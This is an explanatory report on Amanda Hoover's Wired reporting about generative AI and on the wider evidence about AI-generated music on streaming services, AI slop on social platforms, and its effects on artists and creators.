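# Amanda Hoover's Wired reporting on generative AI, creators and online culture

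## Who is Amanda Hoover, and what can be established about her Wired articles on AI?

Amanda Hoover is an American technology journalist who reported for Wired, a magazine about technology and its effects on business and culture, from late 2022 until 2024. Those were the first two years of the boom in generative AI, software that is trained on large collections of existing work and produces text, images, sound or video from a prompt. Her subjects included AI-generated music and students' use of AI to write papers. This account relies on other publications that credit or quote her articles, because the articles themselves were not available, so it can establish more about her career and subjects than about how she covered them.

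### Career

Hoover spent most of her early career on general news. *Amanda Hoover*, a short biography on Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with expert sources, dates her start in digital journalism to 2012. She studied journalism at Northeastern University in Boston and edited for The Huntington News and Tastemakers, a music magazine. She then covered breaking crime news for the Boston Globe and state government for The Star-Ledger in New Jersey. She later became a technology reporter at Morning Brew, a publisher of business newsletters, according to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists. On 24 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Wired hires Morning Brew's Hoover* (Roush, 2022) reported that Wired had hired her after a year at Morning Brew.

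According to Qwoted, Hoover was a general assignment staff writer at Wired, a role with no fixed beat, so AI was one of several subjects she covered. The only Wired article Qwoted lists by title, dated 3 May 2024, is about Adam Neumann's failed bid to buy back WeWork, the office-rental company. Qwoted counts two Wired articles, but the total must be at least three, because other publications credit her with two on AI in addition to the Neumann piece.

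Hoover left Wired for Business Insider as a senior correspondent covering technology. *Business Insider hires Hoover to cover tech* (Roush, 2024) reported the move on 9 September. Both dates come from hiring notices, so her first and last days at Wired may differ from them by some weeks.

### The dispute over training on creators' work

A creator here means a person who makes work for an online audience, whether an artist, writer, musician, video maker or influencer. When Hoover joined Wired, illustrators were already in open conflict with the companies behind image generators. In August 2022, a picture made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts, had won an art contest at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen, who entered it, afterwards declared that art was dead, saying "AI won. Humans lost." Science Friday's *How Will AI Image Generators Affect Artists?* (2022),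 a public radio segment with an accompanying article, described the dispute that December.

An image generator needs a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of internal connections, and a data set to train it on. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network can produce pictures that fit a description. Tina Tallon, who taught AI and the arts at the University of Florida, compared this to art students copying famous works, but noted that a model can take in more art than any person could in a lifetime. The developers of Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion scraped their training pictures from the web, meaning they copied them automatically. Science Friday put the number at hundreds of millions in its broadcast and at billions in its article, possibly because the two figures cover different programs. Many of the pictures were the work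 of living artists, and the developers had not asked their permission.

Artists complained about consent and about their livelihoods, often together, though solving one problem would not necessarily help with the other. Genel Jumalon, an illustrator and visual effects artist, thought the consent problem was easy to fix in principle. Developers could leave out copyrighted pictures and let artists volunteer their work, as Jumalon would have been willing to do. But a generator trained only on volunteered work could still make a passable illustration in seconds, and a client could still decide not to hire an illustrator. Artists especially resented the existing programs because, as they saw it, companies had used their pictures without consent to build a possible competitor.

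American law seemed at the time to favour the companies. Fair use permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and Science Friday described it as protecting a new work that sufficiently transforms the old one. That description is incomplete, because courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original, which is close to what the illustrators feared. Tallon said that recent US cases had found no infringement in training a model on other people's data, but she did not name the cases and added that this might change. These opinions date from December 2022 and are not a reliable guide to current law.

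Jumalon also used Midjourney, but their method shows that an individual artist could only partly avoid the problem. For an illustration that Science Friday commissioned, Jumalon asked the program for the creation of Adam in the style of Jean-Léon Gérôme, a nineteenth-century painter whose work is in the public domain. Midjourney returned 36 images. The segment's producer chose three, which Jumalon painted over and extended in Photoshop before combining parts of all three in a final picture completed by hand. This probably kept most recognisable borrowing out of the result. It did less to address consent, because Midjourney had been trained on the same scraped pictures regardless of the name Jumalon typed.

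Stephanie Dinkins, an artist who had worked with AI for almost a decade, worried about what the data left out. From 2016 she typed variations of "Black woman" into image models, and early on she got back a white figure in a black cloak. By late 2022 DALL-E 2 could produce a dark-skinned Black woman laughing in a field of roses. She accepted that artists might refuse to use the technology, but thought people in general should not, because those who understood it would have some power over it. Her chatbot, Not The Only One, drew on oral histories she had collected from three generations of her family. This answers the consent objection well, but the chatbot's replies did not always make sense. Neither Jumalon's proposal nor Dinkins's project settled whether a developer could gather enough willingly given work to match the scraped data sets.

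Generative AI also changed what people publish online. Many platforms run monetization programmes, which pay creators according to views or other measures of attention. These payments give people a reason to publish AI slop, low-effort AI-generated material produced in large quantities. A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character that people run as a social media personality, often to advertise products. A disclosure label is a notice to the audience that AI made or altered a piece of content.

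### The articles that others credit to Hoover

Independent publications credit Hoover with two Wired articles on AI. One is "AI-Generated Music Is About to Flood Streaming Platforms". *WIRED*, a notice from the public relations agency Jaybird, names her as its author and reproduces a paragraph in which she quotes Martin Clancy, editor of the 2022 book *Artificial Intelligence and Music Ecosystem*.

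In that paragraph Hoover observes that the music industry has often feared an innovation and later embraced it. Clancy agrees that people thought each new thing would be the end of music. The paragraph then describes AI as more than another drum machine, synthesizer or Napster (the file-sharing service that disrupted the record business around 2000) because of its speed, scale and ability to tailor music to the listener. Clancy thinks it can outcompete human musicians and produce an enormous amount of material.

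So Hoover knew the obvious objection to alarm about AI music, that the industry had survived such alarms before, and she quoted someone who answered it. We can't conclude much more from the passage, because Jaybird published it for its quotes from Clancy, and an agency has no reason to reproduce a paragraph in which someone disagrees with him, if there was one. The headline is a forecast, but editors often write headlines, so it may be bolder than her text.

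The article's date is also uncertain. Jaybird's notice doesn't give one, and Hoover's time at Wired only places the article between October 2022 and September 2024. "About to" is a bolder prediction at the start of that period than at the end, so the date matters to anyone checking the prediction against the later growth of AI music.

The other article is "Students Are Likely Writing Millions of Papers With AI", from April 2024. A post with the same title on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, attributes it to Hoover by name. The headline fits figures that the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin released that spring. According to Campus Technology's *More than Half of Students Continue to Use AI to Write Papers* (2024), Turnitin's AI detector had reviewed more than 200 million papers since its launch in April 2023. It rated over 22 million of them (about 11%) as at least 20% AI-written,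 and over 6 million (about 3%) as at least 80%.

"Likely" is the right word for such numbers because they count what a detector flagged, and detectors make mistakes. If this one wrongly flagged one in a hundred human-written papers (an invented rate, to show the scale), it would produce nearly two million false alarms in a collection of that size. Turnitin also had a product to sell, though it did advise teachers to treat detection as one piece of the puzzle and to talk with students about acceptable use. Campus Technology's headline claim that more than half of students use AI to write papers does not follow from these counts, which measure the share of papers, not of students. Hoover's headline stays closer to the data because it refers only to "millions" of papers.

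Hoover may also have written an earlier Wired article, "Use of AI Is Seeping Into Academic Journals—and It's Proving Difficult to Detect". An aggregator's listing credits her, but this is weak evidence, and the byline remains unconfirmed. Greenhalgh (2023), an academic, linked to the article on 17 August in a blog post, *Use of AI Is Seeping Into Academic Journals*, without naming its author. He called it a good article on a worrying trend and wrote that such reports made him doubt whether the proper uses of generative AI would outweigh the problems.

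### Other Wired coverage, and what remains unknown

Hoover's colleagues at Wired also covered AI and online culture, so articles on those subjects can't be added to this short list without evidence that she wrote them. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, an entry for a finalist in technology reporting, describes how Knibbs, a senior writer at Wired, exposed networks of "zombie" sites. These were defunct or abandoned media outlets that new operators had taken over and filled with AI-generated articles, a clear example of AI slop. One entrepreneur in Serbia ran more than 2,000 of them.

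Scire (2023), in *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for*, reported on 6 March that Wired had published rules on its own use of generative AI, setting out which uses it would permit and which were off limits. The citation for Scire's report mentions this division but doesn't list any specific uses. Hoover had been at Wired for less than five months by then, so she worked under published rules for most of her time there. Such rules cover how a magazine produces its journalism and don't show what its reporters thought of AI.

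Several questions about Hoover's reporting can't be answered without the articles themselves. Clancy is the only interviewee in her AI coverage whom an independent publication identifies, so it is unclear whether she also quoted working musicians, streaming companies or AI developers, or how much space she gave each. It is also unclear whether she treated training on creators' work as a wrong, an unsettled legal question or a side issue, since neither confirmed headline mentions it. The total number of articles she wrote on AI is unknown, and the two confirmed titles, only one of which is about creators, are too few to show a settled view of the subject.

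## Has AI-generated music flooded streaming platforms?

The Wired headline "AI-Generated Music Is About to Flood Streaming Platforms", which Jaybird's notice credits to Hoover, came true for uploads but not for listening. In January 2024, less than 1% of the new tracks reaching Spotify each week were AI-generated. Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* that the share was above 40% by November 2025. AI tracks still account for a few percent of listening at most.

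The date of Hoover's article is missing, but most of the growth in AI music uploads came after she wrote it. She had left Wired by September 2024, and in January 2025 AI tracks were still only about a tenth of the uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

### How an AI track reaches a streaming service and earns money

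A user can type a description into a music generator such as Suno or Udio and get a full-length song about a minute later. A subscription of roughly $100 a year covers some 500 songs a month. The major streaming services don't take music directly from the public, so the user sends the songs to a distributor, which formats the audio, adds the title and artist details, delivers the track to the services the user chooses and later collects the royalties. Many distributors charge a flat fee of around $20 to $25 a year, however many songs a customer sends. Wu and colleagues calculate that a person could make and distribute 6,000 tracks a year for about $126, or two cents each.

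Most of the big services pay pro rata. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that an artist whose songs draw a certain percentage of all plays receives that percentage of the royalty pool. Each play of an AI track therefore slightly shrinks everyone else's share. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past 12 months.

These rules reward uploading in bulk and hoping for a hit. Wu and colleagues estimate that 6,000 plays a month earn about $200 a year. At that rate, about 45,000 plays a year would cover the $126, and a single modestly successful track among the 6,000 could get that many. If those plays were spread evenly, each track would get seven or eight, and the uploader would earn nothing. Some uploaders use bots to play their own tracks. One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million fraud of this general kind, according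 to The Next Web (2026).

### The June 2026 study of Spotify

Spotify did not label AI music at the time of the study, so the University of Chicago researchers used Deezer's labels. They began with a data set that Anna's Archive, an activist group, had scraped from Spotify and released in December 2025. It listed 256 million tracks with their artists, release dates and play counts. Removing duplicates left 185 million, of which about 53 million dated from January 2024 or later, when Suno and Udio became popular. The team looked these up on Deezer, which labels any album containing AI tracks, and found matches for 40.7 million.

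The last full week of data, in early November 2025, included 202,046 new AI tracks, 238,646 new human ones, and 60,022 that couldn't be found on Deezer. The AI share was 40% if every unmatched track was human, or 46% if the unmatched tracks are excluded. AI music already made up 5.1% of Spotify's whole catalogue.

Between January and May 2026, 92.7% of AI tracks on Spotify got fewer than 1,000 plays, but so did 67.5% of human tracks. Only 0.1% of AI tracks reached 100,000 plays, compared with 1% of human tracks. Listeners were also less likely to come back to AI musicians after a first big hit. The median daily plays of their later songs were five times those of their earlier ones, compared with 16 times for human musicians.

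The team estimated that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in those five months, or roughly $13.4 million. Only 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000.

To separate slop from other AI music, Wu and colleagues used a cutoff of 30 tracks a month. Only 2.7% of AI artists exceeded it, but by October 2025 they were releasing most of the new AI music. They were not especially good at finding an audience. In the latest month of data, 254 of these high-volume artists produced 1,772 tracks that drew at least 6,000 plays a month, while 2,196 other AI artists produced 6,703. The cutoff measures volume rather than quality, so it misses someone who uploads 20 careless songs a month.

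The researchers also mapped which songs Spotify recommends after which others. AI tracks made up 1.2% of the 33 million tracks in this network, but they clustered together. In a simulation of 500,000 people who started with a popular human song and followed recommendations at random for an hour, 4.4% of sessions included an AI track. After an AI track, the next song was also AI-generated 39% of the time. Real recommendations also depend on a listener's history, which the simulation left out.

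Finally, the team sent eight AI-generated songs to each of 11 distributors, five of which said they did not distribute AI music. Four of those five approved all eight songs. Two distributors rejected 15 songs between them, but neither did so because the songs were AI-generated. The streaming services accepted nearly all of the remaining 73. The researchers later took the songs down.

All the growth figures depend on Deezer's detector. False alarms are probably a much smaller problem here than in Turnitin's counts of student papers. Deezer claims fewer than one for every 10,000 human tracks, which would mean at most about 24 in that November week. Misses are more likely, because the detector failed to flag songs the team had made with two open-source generators, and some altered audio can evade it. The study also omits tracks that Spotify had already deleted and has little coverage of countries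 without Deezer, such as India and Russia. It counted every song on a labelled album as AI-generated, which could inflate the total.

Wu and colleagues describe the data set as covering Spotify's catalogue as of July 2025, yet their weekly counts run to November, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The 40% figure comes from the last weeks of those counts, so it deserves some caution. The royalty estimate is rougher still, since it assigns plays the same value in every country and doesn't separate bot plays from human ones.

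### Uploads and listening

Deezer's counts support the overall trend. Deezer (2025) reported in November 2025 that about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving every day, or 34% of new uploads. That is lower than the Spotify estimate for the same month, but the difference is too small to change the conclusion. By April 2026, Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 a day, or 44% of new uploads. The table adds January 2026 figures from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* and later figures from two company announcements, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

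| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | – |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at the June peak | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

The last two rows give peak shares, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The daily count did not rise between July and October, which could mean that growth had paused or that Deezer reused its summer figure.

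In April, AI music made up a much larger share of Deezer's uploads than of its plays. The 75,000 AI tracks uploaded per day were 44% of the total, which implies about 170,000 new tracks a day, roughly 95,000 of them human. But AI music received only 10 to 30 of every 1,000 plays on the service. Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent. If that rate still held, only about two to five plays in 1,000 came from people listening to AI music.

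Comparing AI's share of daily uploads with its share of daily plays exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the uploads are all new while the plays include decades of famous songs. New songs by unknown humans usually go unheard too. A fairer test compares AI's share of the catalogue with its share of the money. On Spotify, AI music made up 5.1% of the catalogue but earned about 0.3% of the money, roughly a seventeenth of what its share of the catalogue would predict.

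Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce their plays. That can't be the only reason they get few plays, because AI music also did poorly on Spotify, which had no such rule in early 2026. In April 2026, more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were fully AI-generated, but they accounted for less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

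Still, some people do hear this music. AI's share of plays on Deezer at least doubled between November 2025 and April 2026, although bots may account for much of the increase. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey by the pollster Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many listeners probably have AI music without knowing it, although the two figures cover different groups of people and one track in a playlist of hundreds is enough to count toward the 57%.

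Deezer's best-known statistic on whether listeners can recognize AI music is weaker than it sounds. The company says 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a test with two AI songs and one human-made song. If failing meant getting any of the three wrong, someone tossing a coin for each song would fail 87.5% of the time.

### Impersonation, lost income and access

Musicians complain that AI tracks copy them and take their money. The R&B singer SZA told the magazine i-D in March 2026 that she felt "at war" with AI. She objected to AI covers of songs by Olivia Dean, who couldn't collect the money from those plays, and to what she heard as stereotyped imitations of Black music. Wu and colleagues cite press reports of an alleged AI clone of the singer Jorja Smith, and of AI songs that Spotify published as the work of dead artists. All 11 distributors in the study prohibited using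 AI to impersonate existing musicians, though distributors agree on little else about AI.

The complaint about income follows from the pro rata system. In February 2026 several artists' rights groups published an open letter, "Say No To Suno", arguing that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists". It does, but at 0.3% of royalties the average effect on Spotify is small, so a musician who would otherwise have earned $1,000 gets $997. An artist whose voice or song has been copied may lose far more than the average.

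Deezer's announcements cite a much gloomier estimate that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. The estimate comes from a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, a confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. Deezer took part in the study. Saying that revenue could be "at risk" is also a weaker claim than predicting that it will be lost.

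The argument for AI music generators is that they let people make music who otherwise couldn't. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet in Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs performed by an invented singer named Xania Monet. The songs reached the Billboard charts, and the project won a record deal reportedly worth millions of dollars. A poet without a band, a studio or a trained voice could hardly have done this before. The study also offers some support, since more than 97% of AI artists fell below its slop threshold.

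But Jones is a rare exception. Newcomers can make songs with AI tools, but to find an audience they have to compete with the same glut of tracks as everyone else. Some successes have also renewed the complaint about copying. DW reported that "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart, and Wu and colleagues cite an Associated Press story linking its sound to the musician Blanco Brown.

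Listeners seem to distinguish between AI as a tool and AI as a replacement. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement. Warner Music and Universal Music have struck licensing deals with AI music companies that would pay artists who opt in. These deals address consent but don't reduce the number of tracks.

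### How the platforms have responded

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, went furthest by banning AI music outright in January 2026, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare's *Dream Machine* (2026). Tidal cut the royalties AI music can earn.

Deezer began labelling AI music in June 2025, and it withholds royalties from plays it judges fraudulent. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks shrinks the catalogue but can't raise any musician's income, because those tracks were earning nothing. Deezer has also promised to add a setting by the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI music from search results.

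In June 2026, Wu and colleagues wrote that Spotify still had no plans to label AI music publicly or exclude it from recommendations. In August, Spotify announced both measures for the profiles of fully AI-generated artists, which it calls "AI Personas", as Stereogum reported in *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reported that Spotify had kept 50 million tracks out of recommendations by October. Spotify also said that month that it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks", but it had announced the same figure in September 2025, so this isn't evidence of new removals.

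These labels cover different things. Spotify's badge applies to an artist's whole profile, so it may miss AI songs by the roughly 69,000 musicians in the study who released both human and AI tracks. Spotify also asks artists to disclose whether they're human (Carman, 2026), but people passing off an AI artist as human have little reason to answer honestly. Apple Music requires its suppliers to identify any track in which AI made a material part of the song, The Ankler reported, and it also has its own detection software. Deezer relies on detection, but generally labels only fully AI-generated music. In the 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI-assisted songs too.

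Wu and colleagues suggest making bulk uploading more expensive, which would work even where detection fails. Distributors could charge for each track, raise the price for heavy users or check customers' identities. Only three of the 18 distributors on the list the researchers consulted check identities now. CD Baby already charges $9.99 a track, which is about $120 a year for a musician who releases a song a month and about $60,000 for someone who uploads 6,000 songs.

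## How has generative AI changed work and content on social platforms?

Generative AI has increased the number of pictures and videos on social platforms faster than the attention they get. Many professional artists say they have lost work to it, while other creators use it to save money on research, editing and paperwork. No independent publication describes Hoover's reporting on illustrators, video makers or influencers, so the evidence here is about the field she covered, not her articles.

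### Early evidence from Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where artists post illustrations, mostly in the style of anime and manga. It offers unusually good early data because it has required uploaders to mark AI-generated work since late October 2022. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) analyzes the 15.2 million artworks posted there between January 2022 and early January 2024. About 2.5 million of them (16%) were marked as AI-generated.

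New artworks on Pixiv rose by over 50% between October 2022 and May 2023, from about 130,000 a week to about 200,000. Views and comments didn't grow to match. AI images drew about 20% of views, roughly eight points below their share of uploads, and only 12% of comments. Their share of bookmarks was higher, reaching 32% by April 2023, in line with their share of uploads. A good number of users therefore wanted these pictures, and the gap between supply and demand was much narrower than in music.

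The effect on human artists is less clear. The number of people posting a first artwork rose from around 4,000 a week to around 5,000. But the number of new creators who posted only human-made work fell from 69,326 in January to April 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023. Wei and Tyson call this a 4.3% decrease, though their counts give 4.1%. The number of new creators recovered after May 2023, when Pixiv banned AI imitations of a particular artist's style and barred AI work from Fanbox, its linked subscription service.

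Wei and Tyson suggest that loose rules had made the site less appealing to newcomers who draw. That is plausible, but they put anyone who posted both AI and human-made work in a separate category, so a beginner who drew by hand and tried AI once would also have dropped out of the human-only count. Creators with older accounts mostly kept posting at their usual rate, although some artists left in protest in May 2023.

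The pictures also became more alike. Adult images rose from about 20% of new work to over 30%, and images tagged with female characters rose from 41% to 53%. When the researchers excluded the images of female characters, the variety of tags no longer declined. *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation* (2024) raised a similar concern that AI lowers the cost and skill needed to make videos but may make them more uniform.

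Later studies of other sites had mixed results. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) sampled 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers on ArtStation and DeviantArt. Between January 2021 and October 2023, uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt, but fell among DeviantArt artists who had been posting since before 2022. Some of that last decline would have happened without AI, because people in any fixed group gradually stop posting. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) reports that Zhou and Lee found AI had broadened participation and success in another online art community. *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024) found that people on TikTok were more inclined to interact with human paintings than with AI ones, which is consistent with the shortage of comments on Pixiv.

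### How platforms reward mass production

Social platforms reward bulk uploading, as streaming services do, and their recommendation systems can give even an account with no followers a large audience. TikTok's main feed, for instance, often shows videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

Someone who wants to exploit a platform's recommendation system makes and posts many AI videos, then waits to see which ones people like or share. The system treats those responses as a sign of interest and shows viewers more of the same. The uploader then makes near copies of the videos that worked. Once the views are high enough, the platform starts to pay. As of August 2026, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required more than 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026).

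Posting more videos can make up for a lower success rate. Suppose one in 500 AI videos becomes a hit, compared with one in 50 made by hand (both rates are invented). An account that posts 20 AI videos a day would average just over one hit a month, while a person who makes one good video a week would average about one a year.

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this strategy on TikTok and Instagram for the research group AI Forensics. In June 2025, they searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #history and #health, as users in Spain, Germany and Poland would see them. Two people examined the top 30 results of each search without seeing any labels. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery on both dates checked (183 of 720 on 16 June and 161 of 690 ten days later), compared with under 5% on Instagram.

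Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts all consisted of AI imagery. Stanusch and colleagues call these "Agentic AI Accounts", but their test shows only that an account specialises in AI content, and a person could still be doing much of the work. One account had switched from AI crime stories to weight-loss advertisements, and another promoted guides to making money from AI content.

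This fits the account of brute-force posting but doesn't fully confirm it. The researchers had no earnings data, so they inferred the profit motive. They also studied search results, which differ from personal feeds, and found no strong link between AI content and a higher ranking. However, TikTok users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos, so a system that rewards sharing could favour AI videos even if nobody intended it to.

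### What people mean by "AI slop"

Li and Banks studied how Reddit users talk about this material. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six forums, dated January 2023 to October 2025. One researcher sorted the ideas into themes, and the other checked and helped revise them. A post could count toward several themes.

Faults in the content came up most, in 305 posts. They included visual errors such as fused limbs and misspelled signs (108), and scenes of cruelty or other wrongdoing, often involving animals (92). A smaller group (35) objected to content simply because AI had made it. In another 110 posts, people blamed the platforms for pushing AI content. Some had erased a decade of viewing history or pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still couldn't get rid of it. People tried to resist slop or assign blame for it in 103 posts. Entertainment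 came up in 80 posts, 68 of which expressed some enjoyment.

Based on their analysis of online posts, Li and Banks define slop as "audience-contested, AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". Constitutional defects are faults in the material itself. The definition includes "audience-contested" because people disagree about where the label applies, and some who combine AI with a lot of their own work reject it. The researchers searched for the word "slop", an insult, partly in forums devoted to AI failures, so their counts can't show how common each opinion is. About one post in eight still expressed enjoyment, which is notable in a sample likely to skew negative.

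### Lost work, suspicion and virtual influencers

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, most of them in North America and Europe, between October 2025 and January 2026. Almost all (99%) disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. Nine in ten thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and three quarters said it had made their jobs or client base less secure. Fewer (54%) said it had reduced their income, possibly because many artists were describing losses they expected or had replaced the work that disappeared. Others lost their work entirely, including an art director who wrote, "They fired me."

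The survey probably overstates the hostility. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited most of the respondents through social media, and the invitation described the survey as a study of effects on the workplace, which would attract people with a grievance. The written answers show more clearly where the pressure comes from. Artists in corporate jobs described managers who pushed AI as more efficient, while freelancers' clients often discouraged it because of concerns about copyright, quality or reputation. A third of respondents faced shorter deadlines. One illustrator said that AI images had brought in more customers who wanted handmade work.

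The dispute over training AI on people's work without their consent also continues. One respondent tried Midjourney but stopped after learning how its developers obtained their images. Another stopped using Adobe's software for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work.

Artists also have to prove that they didn't use AI, and some now record themselves drawing. In a Chinese community for commissioned anime-style art, people settle accusations with an *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part. An accuser challenges the artist, and both sides often leave money with an intermediary. The artist then draws a new picture live to the accuser's specification, and community members vote on whether AI made the disputed picture.

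A good performance shows that the artist has the skill, but not how they made the earlier picture. An honest artist might also draw badly under that much pressure. None of the interviewees described a bet that the artist won, but only three of them were accused artists, so other outcomes may be missing from the sample.

Influencers also complain of competition from virtual influencers. One of these, Lil Miquela, has 2.5 million Instagram followers and has fronted major brand campaigns, according to Durante's *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (2026). Brands' interest in such characters has gone up and down. Digiday's *Why virtual influencers have died off despite the AI boom* reported that the hype had faded, while Axios' *The rise of fake influencers* (2024) described new ones made with AI.

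In 2026 some brands were testing AI influencers, but Kseniia Petrina, who runs an influencer marketing company, had seen no real proof that they outperformed humans. In Digiday's *The state of generative AI in the creator economy* (2026), she said that a brand may feel safer with a character that can't go off message, but that audiences may not trust it. Her business gives her a stake in the question. The evidence of lost work is better for illustrators than for human influencers, because none of these sources measures how much work influencers have lost.

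### How creators use AI themselves

Creators who make a living from videos and posts seem much more willing to use AI than visual artists are. Digiday's *Creators hire AI like interns as they look to save costs* cites research by Wondercraft that found over 80% of these creators use it somewhere in their work. Wondercraft sells AI audio tools, and its figure includes even minor use. Still, the difference makes sense, because a video maker can use AI for administrative work without giving up the part that viewers come for. Even some of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues used chatbots for marketing keywords or meeting transcripts.

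Max Schneider, who writes, films and edits comic videos, uses ChatGPT to try out ideas, check facts and ask which side a contract favours. April Little, who posts on LinkedIn, uploads her most successful posts to AI tools and asks what to publish and when. She credits her growing engagement for almost $20,000 in brand deals over two months, though without an earlier figure it's impossible to tell how much the advice contributed. Her ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, while a social media consultant charges $50 to $250 an hour. Using AI to review contracts is riskier. Laurie Selkowitz, a lawyer, warned that it may overlook outside rules that a contract depends on and can't fully weigh a client's long-term strategy.

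When creators save money by using generative AI, other people can lose work. Schneider had considered hiring an assistant, a position that pays about $53,000 a year on average in the United States, but he has so far used ChatGPT instead.

Writers who use AI for editing can face the same suspicion as illustrators. Elvi Caperonis, another LinkedIn writer, drafts her own posts and corrects them with Grammarly. The company Favikon still flagged them as AI-generated in a public ranking of authenticity, and she asked it to remove her.

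Some creators use AI for more than routine tasks. Konstantinos Synodinos, who makes business content, uses an AI tool to hold thousands of conversations with his followers in his own voice, and it is unclear whether they know they are talking to AI. This may be risky, since viewers seem to value contact with the actual person. In 2025 YouTube tried answering searches with slideshows that AI had assembled from creators' videos. An executive told Semafor in 2026 that YouTube dropped them because "people just didn't like it". This was only one product, and the explanation comes from YouTube itself.

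### How platform rules differ

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues examined the published rules of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025 and found explicit rules on AI content at 27. Of these, 25 extended existing bans, such as those on impersonation, to AI material. Eighteen had rules or systems for disclosure labels, 17 gave users guidance or controls, and 14 regulated the output of their own AI tools. Only six limited payment for AI content, and five restricted posting or sharing it.

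| Platform | What uploaders must label | Limits on posting, promotion or payment |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Realistic AI images, video and audio | None specific to AI |
| YouTube | Realistic altered or synthetic content | None specific to AI |
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio, but not still images | None specific to AI |
| DeviantArt | Work with a significant AI component | Sellers must label AI work or may have to refund buyers |
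| Pixiv | Work made entirely or mostly by AI | No payment for AI work |
| Medium | AI text and images, except for help such as spell-checking | No payment for AI writing and no promotion of fully AI-generated articles |
| Stack Overflow | – | AI content banned except in user profiles |

The platforms that limited payment were mostly communities for art, writing or music. TikTok and YouTube, where a viral video can pay well, relied on labels, which leave the incentive to mass-produce in place. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. They also found that 58% of the AI content in their first TikTok collection and 41% in the second had neither a label nor any other disclosure. TikTok had added only one of the labels they found, and creators had added the rest.

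YouTube has since tried another approach, updating its guidelines in July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content", which doesn't require proving that AI was involved. In early 2026, the video-editing company Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels were gone from YouTube, Digiday reported.

Stricter rules make mistakes more harmful. Only Pinterest and Vimeo told users how to appeal a wrong AI label. Medium has people review the text its detectors flag, but writers expelled from its payment programme for charging for AI text can't appeal. A mistaken flag like the one Caperonis received could therefore end a writer's income there.

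### How online media describe AI and creative work

*Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) analysed how online media and technology companies had presented these changes. Its researchers ran 18 queries through Google and Bing for pages dated 2020 or later, took the first 90 results for each, and removed duplicates, which left 1,720 results. They kept only sources with more than five articles on the subject. The final sample was 188 articles from 19 sources, plus 19 product descriptions from AI companies.

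The researchers coded these texts and identified five preferences: automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, the idea over its execution, the finished product over the process, and quickly learned skills over slowly learned ones. They concluded that the dominant story favoured the technology, and that journalists and technology companies told most of it, with artists largely absent.

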